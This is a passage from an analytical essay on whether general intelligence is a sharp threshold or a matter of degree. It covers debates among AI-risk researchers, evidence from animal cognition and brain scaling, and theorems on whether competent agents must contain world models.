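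The tic-tac-toe example doesn't show that generality is all or nothing. The game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a short program that knows only the rules can search them all and play perfectly without any practice. Ruthenis could answer that the program is only playing out imaginary games, whereas the person analyses the rules, and that searching every position is hopeless in a larger game. But then the person's advantage is getting more out of the same information with less computation, which is a difference of degree. cfoster0 made a similar point about AIXI, the theoretical agent that plans with every computable model. Practical approximations of AIXI exist, and as far as he knew, switching to them had not improved results nearly as much as other changes had.

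cfoster0 asked Ruthenis whether the threshold was supposed to lie in a mind's architecture, in the algorithms it runs, or in what those algorithms learn. He granted that there is a sharp threshold in architecture, but thought that many animals and old computers were already past it. He saw no sign of a special algorithm that people have and other animals lack. The great change, he argued, was in content, because language allowed people to build up concepts and methods over many generations, and this was a continuous process. Ruthenis replied that a mind without the general algorithm would have no use for all these new concepts, since its planning machinery could not take them in. They got no further, and Ruthenis suggested that they would need mathematical frameworks and experiments to make progress.

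The step about agents that are smaller than their worlds is also weak. A mouse is much smaller than its world and cannot know everything it will meet, but mice have survived for millions of years without being able to model particle physics. They need good models only of the things that matter to them. An agent that had to cope with every possible environment would need to model arbitrary abstractions, but assuming that an agent must do this amounts to assuming that it is already general.

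Ruthenis said what he would expect to observe if there were no threshold. People would often see octopuses carry out successful plans that no human could ever understand, and much of the universe would be permanently baffling. In reality, people can usually work out what an animal is doing and why. cfoster0 answered that most of nature did baffle people for most of history, and that they came to understand it by accumulating knowledge and instruments, not by crossing a threshold in their brains. Another difficulty with Ruthenis's test is that anything beyond human understanding would look to people like an ordinary unsolved problem, and they could still count everything they do understand as a success.

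Another reader tried applying the idea to real minds and kept switching between concluding that humans lacked general intelligence and concluding that most animals and language models had it. Language, writing and the concept of a Turing machine each let people handle problems they could not handle before, so people without these tools lacked general intelligence if it means being able to model anything in practice. If it means being able to do so in principle, with unlimited time and memory, it is hard to exclude a desktop computer.

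The argument is meant to explain the pessimism of Yudkowsky and Soares, but they do not accept its central premise as Ruthenis states it. They treat generality as a matter of degree, and they deny that human intelligence is universal, since people cannot learn to do everything that is physically possible. Ruthenis says that he does not speak for them, and he thinks his disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about words. He gives the example of an AI that can rewrite any of its own mental routines but has an overseer that deletes its Python-programming routine whenever it makes one. The combined system can do less than the AI alone, although the AI's algorithm lacks nothing. Ruthenis can therefore allow that minds differ in breadth while holding that the algorithm inside them is either present or absent. His claim is then about a component, so ranking systems by what they can do will not directly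 confirm or refute it.

### A component that arrives before its effects

Ruthenis accepts that a system with the algorithm may not seem special at first. He calls the moment when training assembles the algorithm a *mechanistic discontinuity*, and expects the jump in capability to come later. Until then, the algorithm may have very little computing power, run only now and then, or give way to older heuristics whenever they conflict with it. The system may also direct it poorly. Ruthenis compares this delay to the thousands of years that people with brains of modern size spent hunting and gathering before they built civilisations.

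The delay could be short. Ruthenis worries that developers will put the algorithm into a system that already has far more computing power than it needs, in which case both changes could happen within a few steps of one training run. He compares this to cases where a network builds a mechanism gradually during training and then improves suddenly when the last part is in place.

This distinction protects the argument from the objection that AI capabilities have grown smoothly. On this account, they would grow smoothly before the algorithm appeared and for a while afterwards. But the distinction makes the argument very hard to test, as Ruthenis admits. If an early general system acts almost exactly like an advanced narrow one, nobody can tell them apart from their behavior.

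Ruthenis takes language models as his example. A model told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" stands for −1 answers 2 when asked for 3 plus vulpnftj, though it has probably never seen the word used as a variable. He supposes that the network contains something like a form with blanks for a variable's name and value, which it fills in. Larger forms might cover whole equations, and still larger ones mathematical reasoning in general, with blanks for the kind of mathematics involved. With enough forms at enough levels of abstraction, a model could handle almost any request while adapting only in ways its training had prepared.

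Testing such a model on an unfamiliar board game would not settle the matter, because the game might be close to a blend of games it already knew. Ruthenis would accept the invention of a new field of science on the spot as proof of general intelligence, but he thinks any AI that could do this would already be too powerful to control. Otherwise he relies on a "vague felt-sense" that language models' ideas are stale, and on their lack of scientific breakthroughs. He wrote this in 2023 about the models of that time, so it is poor evidence about later ones.

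In his account of the forms, Ruthenis also concedes that a model that can treat one made-up word as a variable can probably do so with any word, and that a model that has mastered a hundred programming languages may be able to pick up another. He says that in the limit this process would lead to full general intelligence, though it might take a prohibitive amount of computation. Someone who holds that generality comes by degrees could agree with nearly all of this. On that view, a system would become more general as its forms became more abstract and numerous, and the special algorithm would be a way to get there with less computation.

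### The algorithm and its approximations

In a later discussion, a critic asked Ruthenis why he defined artificial general intelligence by its internals when its capabilities were what mattered. He answered by comparing it to the distinction mathematicians make between a function and a polynomial that approximates it. He said that people use the correct algorithm for general intelligence, and that there are various ways to approximate it.

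The sine function shows what he means. Its Taylor polynomials come from cutting off this infinite sum after some number of terms:

sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880 − …

The first two terms approximate sine closely when x is small. At x = 0.5 they give 0.4792, and the true value is 0.4794. At x = 3 they give −1.5, but the true value is 0.141. Someone who had tested the polynomial only near zero would mistake it for the sine function. Ruthenis expects approximations of general intelligence to behave similarly. They might be brilliant at some problems and worse than a toddler at others, need much more computing power, or fail to open up new fields without help from a real general intelligence.

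The comparison also weakens his argument. With five terms instead of two, the polynomial gives 0.145 at x = 3, which is close enough for many purposes. No finite number of terms makes the polynomial equal to the sine function, so the difference in kind remains, but enough terms can make the error over any fixed range as small as one likes. If language models approximate the true algorithm in this way, the all-or-nothing difference is real but may have little effect on what the models can do. Ruthenis himself says that an approximation might be powerful enough to wipe out humanity.

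He still considers the distinction useful for forecasting. For example, he thinks that if AI systems are acquiring the same generality that people have, the length of the tasks they can complete should at some point start to grow faster than exponentially. If they are only approximating it, the existing trend might continue. The theory therefore has some observable consequences, though a faster or steadier trend could easily have other explanations. The critic was unconvinced and suspected that there are many cognitive algorithms, which vary along many dimensions, and that "generality" is a loose name for several of them together.

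It is also unclear whether people run the exact algorithm. Ruthenis says that individuals are not generally intelligent when they aren't concentrating, and that instincts often override their reasoning. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to the psychologist Gary Marcus. As Alexander understood him, Marcus took the ridiculous mistakes of OpenAI's GPT language models as proof that they lacked a specific skill, world-modelling, and expected them to remain deficient until somebody worked out how to add it. Alexander answered that people have world models only in the way that they have utility functions. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, and a perfectly rational agent acts to maximize the expected number. Real people's preferences are too messy to fit one exactly. If their models of the world are equally messy, then people merely approximate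 world-modelling too, and may differ from language models in how well they do it.

### Shallow and deep thinking

Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction two years before Ruthenis's essay. In a written conversation, he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed what GPT-3, released in 2020, showed about the path to general intelligence (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). Ngo thought that narrow systems might achieve a great deal. Yudkowsky held that AI could now produce huge quantities of a "subhumanly shallow kind of thinking", but that no amount of it was likely to add up to science.

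"Deep" in this conversation describes a way of thinking, not how much of the world a model covers or how far ahead it predicts. When Ngo asked what deep thinking involved, Yudkowsky mentioned throwing away the generalisations behind one's earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. A deep thinker has to do this in unfamiliar domains where nobody can provide a billion training examples. By this standard, AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, does only a small part of a scientist's work. Yudkowsky said it lacked the concepts needed to invent nanotechnology, as well as the machinery to invent and use such concepts.

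Yudkowsky treated depth as a matter of degree. He thought AlphaGo probably reasoned more deeply than Deep Blue, though less deeply than many people had expected a Go champion would have to. He also described science as a combination of shallow steps, many medium ones and the occasional very deep one. But he expected the ability to do science to appear suddenly, because science doesn't work until all the necessary pieces are available.

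Yudkowsky believed that even unintelligent people have a core of general intelligence that chimpanzees lack, and that narrow AI would not overtake humans at research. Ngo challenged this view because he expected AI to become better than the least able people at scientific tasks before it became generally intelligent. If both were right, narrow AI would have to stop improving somewhere between the least able person and Einstein, which would be an odd coincidence because their brains have nearly the same design. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected the limit lay below the least able person, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

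They then had trouble finding a test. Ngo asked what a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence could do that GPT-3 could not, and Yudkowsky suggested inventing a handaxe without ever having seen one. Ngo doubted that such a person could do that either. Yudkowsky also suggested multiplying six-digit numbers, which he thought many people at that level could learn to do if somebody paid them well. Ngo proposed giving people an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers to basic questions with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that the comparison would be unfair because GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks in that way.

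The distinction between deep and shallow tasks can easily become immune to evidence. In the conversation, Yudkowsky remarked that when AI does something earlier than people expected, one reason may be that the task needed less depth than they had thought. That is sometimes true, as with chess. But if a task counts as shallow whenever a machine succeeds at it, no success can show that shallow methods are enough for deep tasks. To avoid this, tasks must be classified in advance. Yudkowsky named the invention of nanotechnology as a task that would need deep thought. He and Ngo agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science, and Ngo thought mathematics would turn out to be like Go.

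Even if systems were classified in advance, defenders of a threshold could still explain away an apparent counterexample. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that a future system would write correct and original science papers by having "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour". He couldn't rule it out, but thought it more likely that such a system had learned enough shallow things to add up to deep ones. A machine that did original science could therefore mean either that there was no threshold or that the machine had crossed it during training. To tell which, researchers would have to examine how the machine worked or how its abilities had changed during training.

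### Gradual improvement and sudden usefulness

In a September 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky about how quickly AI would transform the world, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI systems improve gradually on any measure one chooses, such as how long they take to do a task or how good the result is. One such task is improving AI without human help. If performance on it also rises gradually, he saw no reason why AI should go from contributing almost nothing to overtaking everyone within a year.

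Yudkowsky thought that such measures could miss the important change. He asked how Christiano would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the figures would capture the qualitative difference that many people felt. A small improvement can also have a very large effect if it supplies the last thing a technology needs to work. Someone with 95% of the technology for a self-reproducing artificial organism does not get 95% of the benefit, or even 10%, because nothing happens until the organism can copy itself. This is a good argument that *impact* can jump while the underlying technology improves steadily, but such a jump does not require a new kind of component.

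They also disagreed about Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about 3,200 points above the 2012 program he used for comparison, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five. After allowing for faster hardware and for ratings that exaggerated the gap, he put AlphaZero about ten years ahead of schedule. He accepted that this was impressive, but argued that surprises become rarer once an industry is large and many people are competing to improve the same thing. Whether or not he is right, the jump took place within a single game. Capability can therefore leap without a system becoming more general, so a leap alone is not a sign that general intelligence has arrived.

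In another conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) returned to Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. The essay says the main disagreement is about what will happen before superintelligence exists. If generality grows by degrees, partly general systems should change the economy first, but if it appears all at once, there may be little warning. The end state can be the same on either view, which is partly why the argument has been so hard to settle.

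### Reasoning about the physical world "at all"

Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to define the threshold. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he says he usually uses "general intelligence" to mean "whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics, category theory, etc." Evolution never selected people for skill at astrophysics, so the ability must be a by-product of something else. The definition helps identify the phenomenon, but "whatever it is" could be one mechanism or a dozen.

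In an earlier discussion of the conversations between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Bensinger had argued that general intelligence is an invention, and that gaining an invention always involves a jump. He counted the first version of Microsoft Word as a jump too, but expected a much larger one when AI could first reason about messy physical environments "at all", even if developers got there just by making something like GPT-3 bigger.

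Another participant replied that AI had already passed this point. GPT-3 could continue a description of a physical scene, Tesla's Autopilot drove cars, and MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned a model of its environment. These systems might reason poorly about the physical world, but the participant thought they met the standard of doing it "at all". Bensinger answered that MuZero and Autopilot did not count in the sense he meant. He could see an argument for counting GPT-3 but did not think it reasoned about the physical world in that sense either.

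The reply is effective because "at all", taken literally, is a very low bar. Even a thermostat responds to the temperature of a messy physical room. Bensinger clearly meant something more demanding, closer to the long chains of reasoning by which scientists and engineers reshape the world, but chains of reasoning can be of any length. Telling a threshold from a high standard requires a criterion that sorts systems independently of how impressive they are. His claim that steady technical improvement need not produce steady improvement in what a system can do is stronger, though whether it does has to be measured.

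### What people have that other animals lack

Both sides cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Humans build telescopes and chimpanzees don't, although the two species separated only about six or seven million years ago. If a small biological change had such large effects, perhaps a small change to an AI system could too.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli made the best-known case for a mental discontinuity between humans and other animals in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They argued that other animals learn relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but that only humans reason systematically about relations between relations, as in analogies. If only humans can do this, the ability is close to what Ruthenis has in mind, because it lets them carry a structure from one domain to another that looks nothing like it.

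Evidence of continuity goes back at least to the psychologist Edward Tolman's *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948). In one experiment it describes, rats learned to reach food by a roundabout path. The experimenters then blocked that path and opened many others that fanned out in different directions. The rats most often chose a path that led almost straight towards where the food had been. A rat that had memorised only a series of turns would have had no reason to prefer it. This suggests that rats form something like a map, though the experiment is not conclusive because a lamp near the food could have served as a landmark.

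Tolman also describes rats that wandered through a maze for days without finding any food. When food appeared at the end, they quickly did as well as rats that had received it all along. They had been learning the layout without a reward. This counts against Ruthenis's claim, made to cfoster0, that built-in reward circuits carry out all learning in animals. It also shows that rats have a world model, though it covers much less than a person's, so having one is not what sets people apart.

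Brains provide further evidence of continuity. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman drew on Suzana Herculano-Houzel's counts of neurons in different species. Brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.6 across rodents and about 1.1 across primates, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 40 times as heavy in a rodent but only about 13 times as heavy in a primate. The elephant's brain is about two and a half times as heavy as a human's and has three times as many neurons, but 98% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which seems to help control the trunk. The human cerebral cortex has about three times as many neurons as the elephant's, although the elephant's weighs twice as much.

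These figures suggest that primates had better "hardware", and that humans got more of it than other primates did. Human intelligence could have evolved without any new algorithm that chimpanzees lack. Shulman leaned towards this view but said that the evidence didn't clearly establish it. He had also looked into why whales and elephants, which could get enough energy to support larger brains, had not become more intelligent, and he did not find the available answers fully satisfying.

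In the same conversation, the analyst Ajeya Cotra said that Yudkowsky had moved the key innovation further back in evolution, to something that let bird and primate brains scale well. She wondered why he expected the corresponding breakthrough in AI to lie in the future, when it might have been the invention of neural networks or of the method for training them. A commenter disputed her account, saying Yudkowsky would argue that primate brains still did not scale very well and that further innovations must have come during human evolution, at least one of which worked for both chipping handaxes and building spaceships.

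Cultural accumulation is a rival to both explanations. A human child inherits the discoveries of thousands of generations, while a chimpanzee has to discover most things for itself. Ngo said he once found the argument from human evolution fairly convincing, but changed his mind after looking more closely at the transition. He argued that humanity's rise was so abrupt partly because of a sharp shift in culture, which he did not expect AI to go through. Humans had no other intelligent species to learn from, and he argued that their development would have been more gradual if they had. AI systems can learn from people from the start, and people can do whatever the systems can't.

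Yudkowsky granted that culture had produced a threshold in human history but drew the opposite lesson. He said that complicated systems, examined closely, usually have some thresholds as well as smooth parts, and that AI's history will probably have strange thresholds of its own. One could arise because developers may be able to run much more of an AI, whereas human brains cannot merge or grow at will. This is a reason to expect surprises of some sort, but no particular reason to expect one at the boundary between narrow and general AI.

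In the exchange with cfoster0, Ruthenis maintained that an animal could not have language or culture without general intelligence, and that the two explanations are therefore equivalent. Another participant asked why, if ordinary animal learning was enough, many more species had not developed cultures like those of early humans. Perhaps a modest initial ability started a cycle in which culture favored the evolution of better brains, which in turn improved culture. A difference in degree could then lead to an enormous difference in results.

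Christiano's essay gives a reason not to apply the comparison to AI. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, and a trait that isn't being optimized can change very suddenly as a side effect of something else. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful and will take any improvement they can find, so usefulness should increase more steadily than it did in evolution.

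### What one general species can show

Ruthenis infers from the human case that any general agent would be general in exactly the way people are. Humans are the only living species that does astrophysics, and their example proves that general intelligence is possible and can run on a brain that uses about 20 watts. But a single example is equally consistent with there being one possible design and with there being hundreds.

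The human case also cannot show which possible cause mattered, because large brains, language, skilled hands, long childhoods and accumulated culture all occur together in humans. To separate them, we would look for species with some of these traits but not the rest, and the most informative ones, such as *Homo erectus*, are extinct. Their absence also makes the gap between humans and other animals look wider than it was. Similarly, if every mammal between a mouse and an elephant in size died out, an observer might conclude that mammals come in two distinct kinds.

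People had brains of modern size long before they had cities or science. Ruthenis reads this delay as a new algorithm gradually reaching its full ability, and cfoster0 could read it as ordinary minds slowly accumulating better ideas. Both accounts predict a long period of slow progress followed by rapid growth, so the timing, too, is little reason to prefer either.

Humans are also an unusual sample, since they are the ones asking the question. As Yudkowsky put it, humanity is "exactly the species that finds it barely possible to do science", because a less intelligent species that could do science would have got there first. The human level may therefore be special only because it was the first high enough for anyone to ask the question. AI researchers are better placed because they can train a series of systems that differ in size, data or design, keep the intermediate ones, and examine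 the internals of each.

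## What theorems say about agents and world models

A proof that every broadly competent agent must have a world model would remove the need to look for one in each system separately. Several researchers have claimed such proofs since 1970. An older theorem proves much less than its paper's title suggests, because it uses a very weak definition of a model. A newer one is about predictive models, but an agent can have the kind of generality it assumes even in a very small world.

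### Robots without models and regulators with them

The best-known case against world models comes from robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. A robot can look at the world whenever it needs a fact, so it doesn't need to store a description. Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour could come from agents that perceive and act in a continuous loop.

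The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a vehicle that shows how little such an agent may need. It has two light sensors at the front, each wired to the wheel on the opposite side. More light on a sensor makes its wheel turn faster, so a lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. Nothing inside it records where the lamp is or predicts where the vehicle will be next.

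Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) accept in *General agents contain world models* that later systems have largely supported Brooks, since engineers have built agents that handle many tasks without an explicit model. But they point to growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models during training.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claimed to prove the opposite of Brooks's view two decades before he wrote. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower. Conant and Ashby concluded that a designer who wants the best and simplest regulator must build a model, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

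Their proof uses three variables. The state of the system, S, varies by chance. The regulator observes S and makes a response, R. S and R together determine the outcome, Z. A successful regulator makes the *entropy* of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero if one outcome is certain and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) works through an example with three equally likely states, three responses and three outcomes, here called A, B and C:

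| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | A | B | C |
| Response 2 | C | A | B |
| Response 3 | B | A | A |

Suppose a regulator makes response 2 in state 2 and response 3 in state 3, and in state 1 tosses a coin to choose between responses 1 and 2. It gets outcome A five times in six and outcome C once in six, so the entropy of the outcomes is 0.65 bits. If it always made response 1 in state 1, it would get A every time and the entropy would be zero. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so the best regulator never randomises between responses that lead to different outcomes.

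In state 2, responses 2 and 3 both lead to A, so choosing between them by coin toss does no harm. But Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity, and the simplest optimal regulator avoids it. The theorem is only that this regulator's response is a function of the state, meaning that it has exactly one response to each state.

Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system, but it can contain very little information about the system. In the example, a regulator that makes response 3 in both state 2 and state 3 is optimal, but its response does not show which of the two has occurred. If one response led to A in all three states, a regulator that always made it would count as a model even though it ignored the state. Braitenberg's vehicle also fits the definition, because its wheel speeds are a function of the light that reaches it. The theorem is therefore compatible with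 Brooks's view. A regulator can also keep entropy low without being useful, as a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350°F would.

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition is so permissive that it covers systems that use no internal model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to outcomes that depend partly on chance. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, acknowledge that artificial life research has produced many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. They try to save the intuition by proving a theorem about how an observer can interpret any agent that regulates successfully. But an observer may find it convenient to describe a thermostat as having a model of the room without the thermostat containing any mechanism that a simpler device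 lacks.

### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth proposed a more demanding version in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He first gives the regulator incomplete evidence about the system and judges it by expected utility instead of entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as though it had calculated the probability of each state from its evidence and used only those probabilities to choose. It need not actually calculate them, just as Alice could drive like Beth without using a map if she memorised enough routes.

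Wentworth gives the regulator its information in two stages, to get a model that is inside the regulator itself. The regulator first sees some data and stores part of it, and learns which task it has to do only when it can no longer look at the original data. Suppose someone reads the weather instruments in the morning and leaves herself the shortest possible note for the afternoon. If her only decision will be whether to take an umbrella, and she should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 30%, the note can be a single word, "take" or "leave". But if somebody may offer her a bet on rain at any odds, the note has to contain the probability itself, because a 40% chance and a 45% chance call for different decisions at some odds.

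Wentworth's theorem applies to a regulator that makes optimal decisions, carries information from one time to another, and stores as little as it can. The possible tasks must also be varied enough that, for any two different estimates of the system's state, at least one task requires different decisions. Under these conditions, the stored information must be an encoding of the full probability distribution over the system's possible states.

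Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one connects world models with generality, because the variety of tasks forces the regulator to store a model. But it doesn't support a sharp boundary between narrow and general systems, since the necessary detail grows with the variety of tasks. If the only bets on offer were at odds of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, the note would need to record only which of ten bands the probability fell into. More closely spaced odds would require a more precise note. The theorem's other conditions are also very strict, and real systems are rarely optimal and often store far more than they need. If the later tasks concern only the current state of the world, the stored information is a state representation and need not predict anything.

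### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with limited error. A world model must therefore support prediction, so a record of the present state is not enough. Their proof assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained, and judges it only by how well it achieves goals.

The *environment* has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities do not change over time, the agent always sees the current state, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A small flat would roughly fit this description for a robot vacuum cleaner, if the furniture stayed in place and the robot could not get stuck at the bottom of a staircase.

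A *goal* is built from sub-goals. Each specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several sub-goals in order, and the number in the longest sequence is the *goal depth*, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

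The *failure rate*, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any agent could have. If the best plan works 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. An agent can therefore have a low failure rate even in an environment where most goals are very hard.

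### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose the robot vacuum has a 0.3 probability of getting stuck each time it drives onto the edge of a rug. A tester can discover this figure by giving the robot an either-or goal. The robot succeeds if it turns left and then gets stuck *at most* three times in ten attempts to drive onto the rug, or if it turns right and then gets stuck *more than* three times in ten. It returns to the edge after each attempt.

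After the opening turn, the robot can do nothing to change its chance of getting stuck. Its best policy is to pick whichever alternative is more likely to come true, and the direction of the turn shows which one it picked. If P is the probability of getting stuck on one attempt, the probability of getting stuck exactly r times in N attempts is

N! / (r! (N − r)!) × P^r × (1 − P)^(N − r)

With P = 0.3 and N = 10, the robot has a 38% chance of getting stuck at most twice and a 65% chance of getting stuck at most three times. A perfect agent therefore turns right when the limit is two and left when it is three. The tester tries every limit from zero to ten and notes where the robot's choice changes. A change at three out of ten suggests a probability of about 0.3. By repeating this for every state, action and possible result, the tester can reconstruct the whole transition model without looking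 inside the robot.

An imperfect agent may change its choice too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.1, the robot in this example still has to change at three, because changing at any other point would reduce its successes too much. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could change at two, three or four, and the tester could conclude only that the probability was around 0.2 to 0.4.

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for driving onto the rug and one for the result. The opening turn adds another, so a goal with N attempts has depth 2N + 1. The example has ten attempts, so its depth is 21.

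### How accurate the model must be

Over N attempts, the robot gets stuck NP times on average, with a standard deviation of √(NP(1 − P)). A standard inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, shows that the change in the robot's choice can be at most √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) away from NP. Dividing by N and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem's limit on the difference between the estimate, P̂, and the true probability:

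|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table shows the largest error that the formula permits in a few cases:

| Goal depth | P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 | P = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.0047 |

At depth 11, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 could estimate a 50% probability as anything from 26% to 74%. At depth 1,001, its estimate must be within about two and a half percentage points. If the goals are long enough, even an agent that performs poorly must have a fairly accurate model. This is true, for example, of an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals of depth 1,001. When the failure rate is very small and the goals are long, the error shrinks faster than the formula shows.

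For rare events, the permitted error can exceed the probability itself. If P is 0.01, it is 0.015 at depth 101. In the rug example, a robot with a 1% chance of getting stuck on each attempt has a 61% chance of never getting stuck in 50 attempts. The right answer to every question the tester asks is therefore "at most", even when the limit is zero, and a robot that believed the rug was perfectly safe would give the same answers. Reducing the permitted error to a tenth of the true probability would require goals with a depth of about 22,000.

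An agent can thus be competent over long horizons and still have no information about some unlikely events. This hardly matters for many purposes, but it does matter when the unlikely event is serious, such as a 1% chance of a fire. Richens and colleagues accept that such agents need only sparse models, which cover the more common transitions.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The formula divides by zero at depth 1, so it can't be used to tell whether the agents themselves are different there. Richens and colleagues addressed this question with a separate theorem about *myopic* agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their next action. They proved that even a perfect myopic agent need not have a transition model.

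Suppose such an agent must choose between two buttons, either of which may turn on a light. If the buttons work with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, it presses the first. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01. For the general proof, Richens and colleagues consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so no one can infer anything about the probabilities from the agent's choices.

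The theorems require a transition model on only one side of the line, which looks like a difference in kind. But the requirement is almost empty at first and tightens smoothly with depth, so there is no jump at the line. For a transition with an even chance of happening and a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error at depth 3 is 0.53, while guessing 0.5 for every probability could never be wrong by more than 0.5. The bound first becomes useful at about depth 5, where the permitted error is 0.37, and gradually becomes stricter from there.

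In this theorem, whether an agent needs a transition model depends on how far ahead its goals extend and how many different goals it can pursue, so the line does not separate narrow systems from general ones either. A system with immediate goals in a thousand domains, each requiring only a ranking of the available actions, would never need a transition model, while an agent with long-range goals in a tiny world would need one. An agent that can pursue only one goal gives a tester far less evidence, because there are no other requests under which to observe its choices.

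### Questioning trained agents

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents whose competence was uneven. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each length, and then used a simplified version of the tester's procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

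With goals up to depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Deeper goals helped mainly with the better-trained agents, probably because the others had little accurate information to extract. Going from depth 10 to depth 600 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for those trained on 500.

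Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered reasonable models, because the agents did well on average. For each amount of training, Richens and colleagues calculated the greatest goal depth at which the agents' average failure rate was at most 4%. The error in the recovered models fell roughly as the inverse square root of this depth, as in the theorem's formula, so agents that could handle goals four times as deep gave about half the error.

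The result is encouraging for extracting models from imperfect agents, but it is weaker evidence that such agents must have models, because these agents were designed to have them. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training record and planned with those estimates, although the extraction procedure had no access to the estimates. A test on agents trained without an explicit model would have been more informative. The environment was also very small, and it is unclear how well the method would work in one with billions of states.

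### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent always sees the current state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Randomness makes the agent's choices less revealing. If the robot vacuum tossed a coin to decide whether to turn left or right, it would achieve the either-or goal half the time, whatever its chance of getting stuck. An agent with no information could therefore have a failure rate of 0.5 or less on these goals, so Cifuentes requires a rate below 0.5. The tester has to measure how often the agent makes each opening move and look for the limit at which it starts to favour the other one. The guarantee is also looser. For an even chance, 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, it allows an error of about 0.12, compared with 0.075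 for an agent that never acts at random.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the rug example, the either-or goal includes every possible sequence of results, which means 1,024 sequences for ten attempts and more than a quadrillion for fifty. In Cifuentes's version, each goal offers only two sequences. For example, the robot might have to choose between getting stuck on its next attempt and completing several attempts in a row without getting stuck. If P is 0.3, it has a 30% chance of getting stuck on its next attempt, a 34% chance of completing three in a row, and a 24% chance of completing four. A perfect agent would therefore choose completing three over getting stuck, and getting stuck over completing four. From these two choices, we can infer that P lies between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer sequences, the error falls roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n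 of the original formula.

This improvement weakens what the theorem means by "general". An agent that is competent at a modest set of simple choices must have a world model, even if it hasn't mastered every complicated goal its environment allows.

More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds if the agent cannot see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. With its camera covered, the robot can move at random and will still eventually drive onto the rug ten times, completing one of the two alternatives without noticing. Its only real decision is still the opening turn, and it needs the right probability to make that decision well.

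Cifuentes admits that this is odd and suggests two ways it might change. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the real state of the world, an agent to which everything looked the same would not need to know any transition probabilities. If the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, moving at random would no longer be good enough, and the theorem might fail for hidden states.

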